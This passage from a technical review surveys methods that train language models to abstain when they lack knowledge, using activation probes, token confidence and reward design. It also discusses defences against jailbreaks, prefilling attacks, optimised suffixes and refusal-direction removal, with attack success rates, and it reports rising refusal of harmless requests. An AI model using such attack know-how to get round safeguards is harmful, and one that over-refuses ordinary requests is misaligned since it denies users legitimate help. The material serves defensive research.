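These measurements don't establish that a shared direction caused the side effects. Knowledge training also cut Llama's score on school maths problems from 65.5% to 42.3%, so some of the changes may come from general damage during fine-tuning. A control model trained for the same number of steps on ordinary answers would help separate the two explanations. A more direct test would prevent training from moving the activations for harmless requests along the shared direction, then check whether the extra refusals disappear.

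## How can a direction choose the training examples?

To train a model to abstain, developers first need questions it can't answer. The simplest way to find them is to test the model and label each question by whether its answer was correct. Some of these labels will be wrong. A probe can help either by supplying the labels itself or by selecting the questions whose labels are most likely to be right.

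### Labels from the model's mistakes

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had a model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. In the version that later papers usually test, the training data keeps the correct answer to each question the model got right and uses a reply such as "I'm not sure" for the rest. The paper's main version keeps every correct answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it, so the model still gives an answer before saying whether it is sure.

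One of their test sets, ParaRel, has questions about simple facts, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. After ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, LLaMA-7B got about 64 of every 100 questions right and 36 wrong. After R-Tuning with the "I'm not sure" replies, it got 38 right and 6 wrong and abstained on 56, so it made far fewer errors but also gave many fewer correct answers.

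Bad labels may explain some of that loss. Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B got 26.8% of the test questions right on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing gets about 25%. If it did about as well on the training questions, most of the questions labeled as known were ones it had guessed correctly. Formatting can cause the opposite error, because Zhang and colleagues looked for the correct answer only in the first few tokens of a reply. A model that wrote a long introduction before "Bulgaria" would learn to say "I'm not sure" about a question it had answered correctly.

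Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, looked for these problems in the activations. For each question labelled "I don't know", they found the most similar known question by cosine similarity of final-layer activations. Many pairs had similarities above 0.97 but opposite labels. Training on such pairs pushes the model both to answer and to abstain on nearly the same input, which Zhu and colleagues blame for over-abstention. They report that training on right-or-wrong labels cut accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions. Prompts in the same format can have similar activations even when the questions differ, so a similarity of 0.97 may be less striking than it looks.

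Labels can also go out of date during training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it on MMLU. The probability it gave the correct option rose for 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 0.5. Some of these increases may have been too small to change the answer, but any question the model could now answer would have an outdated label.

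The proposed solution, CRaFT, removes questions from the "I don't know" set if the model improved on them in this trial run. It then keeps the known questions on which the model was most certain and the unknown ones on which it was least certain. For open questions, CRaFT measures certainty by the similarity between ten sampled answers, so it uses activations to diagnose the problem but not to choose the examples.

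### Labels from a probe

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) used a probe to choose training data for longer texts. They had three models write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, and split each text into claims. A logistic probe on a middle layer predicted which claims were true. They deleted the claims it marked as false, merged the rest back into a text, and trained the model on the result. If no claims were left, they replaced the text with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" followed by the person's name.

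They compared the probe with a fact-checking program that had access to a reference document. For Mistral-7B on biographies, these shares of the claims were correct after training:

| How the claims were chosen | Correct claims | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| At random | 53.4% | 28.5% |
| By the fact-checker | 69.5% | 27.6% |
| By the probe | 76.6% | 29.3% |

The fact-checker left fewer false claims in the training data, but the probe produced the more accurate model. Newman and colleagues suggest that training a model on unfamiliar facts encourages it to make things up, even when the facts are true. They kept the number of claims equal across these methods, so the probe's advantage didn't come just from shorter texts. However, the probe tended to keep less detailed claims, which are easier to get right. Its advantage over the fact-checker ranged from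 0.1 points for Llama-2 on plot summaries to 7.9 points for Mistral-7B on medical terms.

An and colleagues adapted the idea to short questions and called the method Probe-Tuning. It works like R-Tuning, but labels each question using a probe's prediction of whether the model knows the answer. A question the model got wrong because of formatting can therefore keep its correct answer as the training target, and one it got right by luck can be relabeled "I don't know."

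A linear probe could correct some of the right-or-wrong marks it learns from, because it has to fit thousands of questions with a single boundary and can't match every mark caused by luck or a formatting error. These accidents should partly cancel out if they are unrelated to the activations. Otherwise the probe can learn them too. For example, a model might always write long introductions to geography questions, which could cause formatting errors on that topic.

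### Dropping questions near the boundary

GeoDe, the method that An and colleagues proposed in April 2026, also drops the questions about which the probe is least certain. It works as follows:

1. Have the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Train a logistic probe to predict these marks from the model's final-layer activations.
3. Use the probe to score the rest of the TriviaQA training set, about 77,600 questions.
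4. Keep the 25% of questions farthest from the probe's boundary, counting both sides together.
5. Pair those on the "known" side with their correct answers and those on the other side with "I don't know", then fine-tune the model.

One version reads the activation at the last token of the question, before the model answers. The other has the model write an answer first and reads the activation at the end of that answer.

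For an activation *x*, the signed distance from the boundary is

*d*(*x*) = (*w·x* + *b*) / |*w*|,

where *w* and *b* are the probe's learned weights and constant, and |*w*| is the length of *w*. (The paper prints an absolute value in the numerator, but the method needs the sign to choose the label.) Suppose |*w*| is 2 and three questions have scores *w·x* + *b* of 5, 0.3 and −4. If the 25% cut falls at a distance of 1.5, the three methods treat them like this:

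| Score | Distance | Probability of "known" | Model's answer | R-Tuning | Probe-Tuning | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.993 | Marked wrong for its format | "I don't know" | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.574 | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct answer | Dropped |
| −4 | −2 | 0.018 | Right by luck | Correct answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

|*w*| is the same for every question, so ranking questions by distance gives the same order as ranking them by how far the probe's probability is from 0.5. GeoDe therefore keeps the questions on which the probe is most confident.

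The second question also shows a risk of Probe-Tuning. The model answered it incorrectly, but the probe places the question slightly on the "known" side, so the training teaches the model an answer it may never have learned. GeoDe avoids many of these cases by dropping questions near the boundary.

The fine-tuning itself is standard. For a training set *D*, it minimises

*L* = −Σ_(*q* in *D*) Σₜ log *p*(*yₜ* | *I*, *q*, *y*₍<ₜ₎),

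where *I* is the instruction, *q* the question and *yₜ* the *t*-th token of the target reply. If "I don't know" consists of three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.98, the loss is about 3.00 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 3.07. Nearly all of it comes from the first token, where the model has to start abstaining instead of answering. R-Tuning uses the same loss. The probe affects only which questions are in *D* and which reply each one has, and developers can discard it after training.

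### How much does it gain?

An and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA questions and tested them on four datasets. Their prompt baseline tells the model to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know, and includes six worked examples, three of which abstain. These are the reliability scores, which combine the scores for answering and abstaining:

| Model | Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
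|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | Prompt | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama3 | R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama3 | Probe-Tuning, question | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama3 | GeoDe, question | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Llama3 | Probe-Tuning, answer | 73.4 | 56.9 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama3 | GeoDe, answer | 76.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3 | Prompt | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
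| Qwen3 | R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 | Probe-Tuning, question | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 | GeoDe, question | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3 | Probe-Tuning, answer | 74.1 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 | GeoDe, answer | 75.6 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 22.8 |

On TriviaQA, most of GeoDe's gain over the prompt comes from training itself. With Llama3, GeoDe beats the prompt by 28.3 points and R-Tuning alone beats it by 25.6. With Qwen3, GeoDe's gain is 14.4 points and R-Tuning's is 11.8.

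The results are different on Natural Questions. R-Tuning is no better than the prompt there, so any gain has to come from the probe. GeoDe adds 5.3 points for Llama3 and 1.8 for Qwen3. With Llama3, the prompt still scores higher on answering (61.4 against 54.0), while GeoDe scores much higher on abstaining (78.4 against 56.3). A developer could reasonably prefer the prompt if wrong answers do little harm.

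Using the probe only to assign labels hardly helps. Across both models, both versions and all four datasets, Probe-Tuning scores higher than R-Tuning in seven comparisons, lower in eight and the same in one. GeoDe scores higher than Probe-Tuning in all 16, by 2.7 points on average. These scores are averages over three runs with no measure of spread, so a difference of half a point means little, but GeoDe's lead in all 16 comparisons is unlikely to be due to chance.

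The pattern mostly held in smaller models. GeoDe beat R-Tuning in seven of eight comparisons on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The exception was Natural Questions with Qwen3-1.7B, where GeoDe scored 53.8 and R-Tuning scored 54.1.

An and colleagues also tested the methods on questions with supporting passages, using one set in which the passage contained the answer and another that added text related to the question but without the answer. On the second set, the original model got 63.8% of the questions right and the rest wrong. The answer version of GeoDe had more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the prompt, R-Tuning or the answer version of Probe-Tuning:

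| Method | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 52.7% | 23.6% |
| R-Tuning | 50.4% | 15.3% |
| Probe-Tuning, answer | 50.0% | 15.7% |
| GeoDe, answer | 53.4% | 13.0% |

This is the clearest case for GeoDe over prompting, because it doesn't depend on how bad a wrong answer is. Without the added text, the choice is less obvious because GeoDe had slightly fewer right answers than the prompt (55.8% against 58.1%) but about half as many wrong ones (9.2% against 17.9%).

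The extra text could also mislead the probe. When the question was where Latin came from, the probe gave a 60.5% chance that the model knew the answer. That chance fell to 45.6% when the model read the passage containing the correct answer, "Italic languages." A related passage without the answer then raised it to 72.1%, and the model answered "River Tiber."

R-Tuning made Llama3 abstain at least 91% of the time on three sets of unanswerable questions, which left little room for improvement. With Qwen3, the question version of GeoDe abstained on 94.5% of questions about invented entities, compared with 78.2% for R-Tuning and 85.9% for the prompt. On questions that contradict common sense, this version of GeoDe did no better than R-Tuning (67.6% against 67.5%). These sets contain no answerable questions, so they don't measure over-abstention.

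### Are the dropped questions really noisy?

An and colleagues call the region near the boundary a "gray zone", where the model's internal state is ambiguous. To test whether training on these questions does harm, they trained Qwen3-8B on three different quarters of the data:

| Questions used for training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the boundary | 77.6 | 61.6 |
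| Middle of the range | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest to the boundary | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| R-Tuning's random selection | 75.0 | 58.7 |

The ranking fits their account, but the differences are small given how noisy the data is supposed to be. The probe's AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than guessing, on the tenth of questions nearest the boundary. Yet a model trained on the nearest quarter beat the prompt by 10 points on TriviaQA. Perhaps even poor labels can teach the model what an abstention looks like, and its existing signals then partly determine when it abstains.

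The answer version gave a similar ranking on TriviaQA, with 75.6 for the farthest quarter, 74.1 for the middle and 70.5 for the nearest. However, all six scores reported for its middle quarter match Probe-Tuning's exactly, so one row may be a copy of the other, or both may come from the same run.

A probe can also be uncertain about a question that the model can answer reliably. Other studies found clearer abstention signals in the middle layers, so a final-layer probe might miss some of the information the model holds. The gray zone would then partly reflect a weakness of the probe, and GeoDe would be removing questions that a better probe could label correctly.

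The amount of data matters as well. This is how Qwen3-8B's reliability changed with the share of questions kept:

| Share kept | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 68.1 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 19.1 |
| 12.5% | 73.4 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 20.4 |
| 25% | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 75.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 20.9 |
| 75% | 75.4 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 20.6 |

Keeping 6.25% leaves about 4,900 questions, too few for good results. When 50% or more are kept, GeoDe is less than a point better than R-Tuning on three of the four datasets and slightly worse on the fourth. The main comparison uses the same test sets, so if An and colleagues chose 25% because of these scores, the main results slightly overstate the gain.

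Dropping questions could also change the mix of known and unknown ones. In a separate experiment, An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share with real answers. As that share rose, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. If the farthest quarter has a different share of known questions than a random sample does, some of GeoDe's gain could come from the mix. Training every method on the same mix would separate this effect from the effect of choosing questions by distance.

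### Signals from outside the activations

Many developers can see a model's output but not its activations. They can select questions by the consistency of the model's answers, or by the probabilities of its output tokens if the interface provides them.

Zhang and colleagues tried the first approach in a variant called R-Tuning-U. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured their spread by the entropy −Σ *pⱼ* ln *pⱼ*, where *pⱼ* is the share of samples giving answer *j*. If eight answers are "Bulgaria" and two are "Romania", the entropy is 0.50. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. They marked the half of the questions with the highest entropy as "unsure". In 8 of 12 comparisons, R-Tuning-U ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than standard R-Tuning did. Marking questions this way doesn't require the correct answers, although the training still used correct answers as target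 replies.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used the probabilities of the model's own answer instead. For an answer of *m* tokens *t₁* to *tₘ*, the confidence is

*s*(*q*) = (1/*m*) Σᵢ log *p*(*tᵢ* | *q*, *t*₍<ᵢ₎).

An answer with two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of −0.51, the mean of their natural logs, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.6. Asaria and colleagues taught the model to say "I'm not sure" on the questions with the lowest confidence and to repeat its own answers on the rest, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They compared it with an R-Tuning-style method that used right-or-wrong labels, adjusting the threshold so that both models answered roughly the same share of 700 test questions.

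| Model | Wrong answers, untrained | Wrong answers, trained with labels | Wrong answers, trained with confidence | Questions answered (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

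(The columns for wrong answers give shares of the questions each model answered.)

Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between the two kinds of training, but their test could have missed a fairly large difference. Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 56 questions, so its 28.6% has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 12 points. Both methods also produced very cautious models. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B got 55.5% of the questions right, assuming it answered all of them. After confidence training, it answered only about 32% of all the questions correctly.

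Checking for low token probabilities can't catch wrong answers that the model gives confidently. In one analysis, these made up 36% of all items. Because the method trains the model to repeat its confident answers, it reinforces these mistakes. Asaria and colleagues suggest activation probes as a remedy but didn't test any.

Agreement between samples can also guide reinforcement learning. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) sampled ten answers, grouped them by meaning, and rewarded the model for saying "sure" if its answer belonged to a group of at least five and "unsure" otherwise. They also rewarded correct answers, so their method needs labels. Without that reward, the model declined to answer almost every question.

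They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel and tested it on other datasets. These are the reliability scores:

| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, "I don't know" | 63.2 | 44.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Prompt, "unsure" | 69.3 | 55.0 | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, one entropy score per question | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
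| Reinforcement learning, agreement for each answer | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning was best on ParaRel but worse than at least one of the prompts on every other dataset. It scored 74.4 on TriviaQA when An and colleagues trained the same model on TriviaQA questions. The two papers mark answers differently, but the original model got a similar share right in both (68.4% and 65.6%), so marking is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap. The choice of training dataset apparently matters much more than the choice between a probe and right-or-wrong labels.

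### Do activations add anything?

The most direct evidence comes from another variant of R-Tuning in the GeoDe experiments. It samples ten answers to each question and keeps only the questions the model gets right every time or wrong every time. Like GeoDe, it removes questions the model is unsure about, but without using activations. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions. An and colleagues call it inferior to GeoDe, but only the question version of GeoDe scored higher (77.6 and 61.6). The answer version scored 75.6 and 60.0.

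Removing doubtful questions seems useful, but using activations to find them adds at most a point or two in this comparison. The comparison covers only one model and two datasets, and nobody has yet run the same test against token confidence. A good test would select questions by probe distance, token confidence, agreement between samples, and combinations of these, while keeping the number of questions and the share of known ones equal across methods. It should also include a classifier that uses only the question's text, since Kazei found that such classifiers can match much of a probe's accuracy.

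Activations are most likely to help with confidently wrong answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times with high probability, the question counts as known by both agreement and token confidence. A probe could still mark it as unknown if the activations for such answers differ from those for correct ones. None of these experiments reports how often that happens.

Activations have a clearer advantage in compute. Once the probe is trained, the question version of GeoDe can score a question by running the model over its text once, without generating an answer. Sampling ten answers to each of the 77,600 remaining TriviaQA questions would take 776,000 responses. Token confidence needs only one response per question and no labelled data, so it may be the better choice when labels are scarce.

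## How can activations enter the training objective?

GeoDe and similar methods use activations only to prepare the training data. Developers can also use activations during training by defining a loss on them, perturbing them, or scoring the model's outputs with a probe.

### A loss on the activations

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to open its response with words such as "I'm sorry". Attackers can prevent that opening with many kinds of jailbreak. In a prefilling attack, they write the first words of the response ("Here is how to") and let the model continue. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to stop a model from completing a harmful response even after such an attack has bypassed the refusal. The method trains on the activations the model produces while it processes harmful text.

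Their method needs two sets of text. The "circuit breaker" set contains harmful responses. The "retain" set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that look suspicious and, for Llama 3, examples of correct refusals. A frozen copy of the original model and a copy with trainable low-rank adapters both read each text. If *h*₀ is the activation in the frozen copy and *h* is the one in the copy being trained, the loss on harmful text is

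*L*ₛ = max(0, cos(*h*₀, *h*)),

where cos is the cosine similarity. The loss on retained text is the distance between the two activations:

*L*ᵣ = |*h*₀ − *h*|.

With *h*₀ = (1, 0), the loss on harmful text works out like this:

| New activation *h* | Cosine similarity | Loss *L*ₛ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.2, 0.98) | −0.2 | 0 |

Training rotates the activation only until it is perpendicular to the original one. Without the cut-off at zero, the loss would be lowest at a cosine of −1, where the new activation points in the opposite direction. That would be a strange target, since a later layer could in principle recover the original information by reversing the sign.

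The weights of the two terms change during training. At step *t* of *T*, the total loss is

*L* = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*)*L*ₛ + *α*(*t*/2*T*)*L*ᵣ,

where *α* is a constant. At the start, the two copies are identical and only the harmful term counts. By the end, both terms have a weight of *α*/2. Halfway through, with *α* = 1, a cosine of 0.8 on harmful text and a distance of 0.4 on retained text, the loss is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70.

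This loss pushes the activations away from their original values without specifying where they should go or what the model should write in place of the harmful text, and the response usually breaks down. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, object that the output tends to be gibberish instead of a clear refusal. Zou and colleagues suggest that training could push the activations towards a refusal direction instead, but they left this to future work. They also suggest detecting the disruption with a probe and showing the user a standard message.

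The model can still refuse in words if it already knew how to. To protect this ability, Zou and colleagues included refusals in Llama 3's retain set. They also removed the users' requests from the harmful examples, leaving only the responses, because a request on its own would trigger a normal refusal and the disruption is meant for cases where that refusal has failed.

The researchers tested the method in ten settings, nine of them with an attack. The average share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. The success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. When the researchers gave the trained Llama the opening words of a harmful answer, its activations diverged from the original model's during those words, before it had written anything itself.

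Scores on general tests barely changed, but Llama refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%, and Mistral refused 3.4%, up from 2.0%. Models trained on one category of harm were best at resisting requests from similar categories, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less general protection than training on a broad one.

A gate achieved much of the same protection. Zou and colleagues trained a small neural probe to separate activations on the two sets of text. It checked every token of the response, and the system replaced the response with a refusal if any token scored above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the gate and the retrained model stopped about the same share of ordinary requests. Averaged over five settings, harmful requests succeeded this often:

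| Model | Original | With the gate | Trained on the activation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The gate also gives the user a readable refusal, so a developer who controls the deployment might well prefer it. But the attackers in this test didn't know about the probe and made no attempt to evade it. (Yunis and colleagues have since used the same loss for scoping, with off-topic requests in the role of harmful ones.)

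### Training without the refusal direction

Xie and colleagues developed DeepRefusal to train a model to recover from a jailbreak and still refuse in words. They observed that jailbreak prompts reduce the model's activation along the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found by comparing harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction should therefore imitate a successful jailbreak without requiring any jailbreak prompts. DeepRefusal removes it during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway.

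They compute the direction *r̂* once, before training. On each training pass, they select each layer with probability *p*, and each token within a selected layer with the same probability. Like Joad and colleagues, they then subtract the activation's component along *r̂* at each selected token. With *p* = 0.5, the setting they recommend, this changes a quarter of all layer-token pairs on average.

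Training uses the standard fine-tuning loss, and the target response to a harmful request is a refusal. Some examples include the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learns to stop partway through. The training set had 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary ones and 500 meant to limit over-abstention. Training took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

Xie and colleagues tried several values of *p* on Llama-3-8B. The *p* = 0 row is the baseline for measuring the effect of removing the direction, because it uses the same training data and harmful openings but leaves the direction in place. All columns are percentages, and lower is better.

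| *p* | Request hidden in code | Optimised suffix | Refusal direction removed by attacker | Prefilling | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 34.0 | 79.7 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 22.0 | 73.5 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

The protection against prefilling comes from the harmful openings. It is already present at *p* = 0, and when the researchers kept the random removal but dropped the openings, prefilling worked 83.7% of the time. Removing the direction helps against the other attacks but increases over-abstention. The test of harmless requests had only 200 prompts, so the increase from 20.0% to 28.5% could be partly due to chance, but the rise across the whole table is too large for chance to explain.

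The fourth column depends on an attacker who can edit the model's activations. Xie and colleagues call this unrealistically strong for a model that people can only reach through an interface. A developer of such a model has less reason to accept the over-abstention at *p* = 0.5. However, the suffix attack, which adds a string of characters found by automated search, still succeeded 22% of the time at *p* = 0.3.

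The trained model doesn't seem to depend on the old direction. Removing either the original model's direction or a newly computed one had almost no effect at *p* = 0.5. The model may have learned several ways to refuse, or one that this method of finding directions misses. Two variations failed against the same attack, which succeeded 77.4% of the time when the researchers used a different direction for each layer and 75.8% when they recomputed the direction during training. The recomputed directions were unstable.

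Results on other models were less consistent. Removing the newly computed direction from Llama 2 still succeeded on 36.9% of requests. Hiding the request in code succeeded on 73.5% for Mistral, compared with 15.4% under the activation loss of Zou and colleagues. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94, but most of that drop was already present after plain refusal training. Xie and colleagues report that the rival method reduced maths ability much more, but the two scores they give for it on Llama 3 are identical to those for Mistral, so they probably copied the wrong row.

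The same method could be tried on missing knowledge, by removing the missing-knowledge direction while the model learns to say "I don't know". This may have little effect, because removing that direction in Aaliyan's experiment hardly changed how often the model abstained, so the model would have little to recover from.

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning removes directions from the activations during training with much the same arithmetic as DeepRefusal, but its purpose is to avoid strengthening a concept. The developer picks a concept that the training data might reinforce by accident and removes it while the model learns the intended task. After training, the model runs without this intervention. The two methods have opposite effects because their training targets differ. DeepRefusal strengthens refusal because its target responses are refusals, so the model has to find another way to produce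 them. In Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, the model can learn its task without the unwanted concept, so training is less likely to strengthen it.

### A reward from a probe

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, something scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For factual text, scoring takes the most work because a person or program has to look up each claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced the lookup with probes, a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in showing that activations are useful for training.

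Gemma-3-12B-IT first answered about 20,000 questions designed to draw out long, detailed responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, extracted nearly five million claims from the responses and checked them. It found support for 65% and marked 23% as unsupported, with the rest unclear. Gemma then tried to correct the unsupported claims, and Gemini judged that only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error.

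From these labels, the researchers trained probes to find claims, to estimate whether a claim is false, and to grade corrections and retractions. The probes are small attention networks, more flexible than a linear probe. Training then runs as follows:

1. The model writes a response, and the probes pick out claims with an estimated probability of at least 0.7 of being false.
2. In a separate prompt, the model looks at the claim again and decides whether to maintain it, correct it or retract it. It writes a continuation to match, and does this 32 times for each claim.
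3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each attempt. The correction probe or the retraction probe scores the attempt from the frozen copy's activations.
4. Training raises the probability of attempts that scored above the average for that claim.

In one example, the trained model wrote that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, then continued "actually, let me check that" and changed the number to seven. Unlike this correction, a retraction admits doubt without supplying a replacement, so it is a kind of abstention on one claim within an answer.

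Retractions are easier to write than corrections, and a model rewarded equally for both might retract everything. Prasad and colleagues therefore pay less for them. If the probe gives a correction a probability *p* of having fixed the error, the reward is *p*, limited to the range 0.1 to 0.95. For a retraction, it is

0.65 × (*p* − *λ*),

with the same limits on the part in brackets. The penalty *λ* starts at zero and changes after each step by 0.2 × (*s* − 0.4), where *s* is the share of retractions among the valid attempts. Suppose *λ* is 0.1 and both probes give 0.9. The correction earns 0.9 and the retraction earns 0.52. If 60% of attempts are retractions, *λ* rises to 0.14 and the same retraction earns 0.49.

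The original Gemma also judges each attempt in words, because the probes learned to detect only whether an error was resolved. Illegible attempts get −0.2, and attempts too vague to show what was wrong get 0. A correction that gives some specifics, but not enough, can earn at most 0.65.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter post about the same work, explains why the probes read a frozen copy of the model. During training, the probes never read the activations of the model being trained, so it can raise its score only by changing what it writes. This makes training less likely to corrupt the probes.

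### What the 58% measures

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but the trained model does not achieve this on its own. The probes have to keep running after training, flagging claims and prompting the model to reconsider them. These figures are averages over three runs on 999 test questions:

| Stage | Hallucinations per response | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
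| Trained model, no probes running | 15.8 | 10% |
| Corrections and retractions inserted as the model writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| Less 3.1 that the model corrected or retracted, plus 0.9 correct claims that it wrongly changed | 7.4 | 58% |

Most of the reduction comes from inserting corrections into the text while the model is still writing. The model then has fewer mistakes to build on, and having its own corrections in context may also make it more careful. In the last row, a retracted claim counts as resolved, even though the user reads the false claim first.

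The same probes also reduced hallucinations by about 31% without any reinforcement learning, when the original Gemma ran with them and inserted its own corrections. The trained model reduced them by 57% with one attempt at each correction and by 58% when the probes chose the best of 32 attempts. Training with the probe reward therefore accounts for roughly 26 points of the reduction, partly through better corrections and partly through fewer mistakes afterwards.

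The improvement in the corrections themselves is clear. These are the results for false claims that the probes caught, with one attempt each and nothing inserted into the text:

| | Corrected | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 4% | 13% |
| After training | 17% | 36% |

Gemini, rather than the probes, graded these outcomes, so the model hadn't just learned to score well on the probes that rewarded it. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so any systematic errors it made would affect both the reward and the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked a sample by hand for such errors.

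Training made the model worse at keeping correct claims that the probes flag by mistake. The original Gemma kept about 37% of them, while the trained model kept almost none. This is expected, because the reward rules give no credit for keeping a claim. With about one false alarm per response, the trained model changes or withdraws roughly one correct claim in each long answer. The 58% already accounts for this, but losing a true fact may matter more to a user than the formula assumes.

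In about 3% of responses, one mistaken retraction spoiled the rest. For example, when asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real legal case, the model withdrew a claim, saying it wasn't familiar with the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

Without the probes running, the trained model seems much like the original. It didn't reduce its errors by making fewer claims, since it made almost as many per response (63.4 against 63.6). Its responses won 50.9% of the comparisons judged by Gemini. Most scores on general benchmarks stayed within a point, but MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

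Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma model write up to 256 repairs for each flagged claim, then compared ways of picking the best one. A single attempt corrected or retracted 17% of false claims. Choosing among 256 repairs by Gemma's own written scores out of 10 raised this to 22%, and choosing by the probes raised it to about 34%. The activations evidently carried information about repair quality that the written scores did not.

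In an earlier version of the project, the researchers also used Gemma's written marks as the reward, and the model hallucinated more. Fine-tuning on the data for the correction probe raised the share of corrected claims by only 2 to 4%. The researchers didn't repeat either trial with the final set-up, so the results are weak evidence against those alternatives.

The stronger argument for the probes is that they are cheaper. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search as the reward, compared with about $3,800 with probe rewards. The $3,800 excludes the labelling needed to train the probes, but that labelling happens only once, so the saving grows with the amount of training.

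The baselines don't include a prompt telling the model to leave out names, dates and numbers it is unsure of. Such a prompt might remove many hallucinations from responses that average more than 60 claims each, but it might also remove correct details. It would be worth comparing this trade-off with RLFR's.

### Rewards that don't use activations

When answers are short and easy to check, the reward can be much simpler. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning, like most benchmarks, scores abstentions as wrong answers.

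The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the responses to a question with each other. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model abstains twice and answers wrongly twice. The rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1, so the adjusted scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and training favours abstaining. With the ordinary reward, all four responses would get −1 and the model would learn nothing from the question. An abstention scores above average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones.

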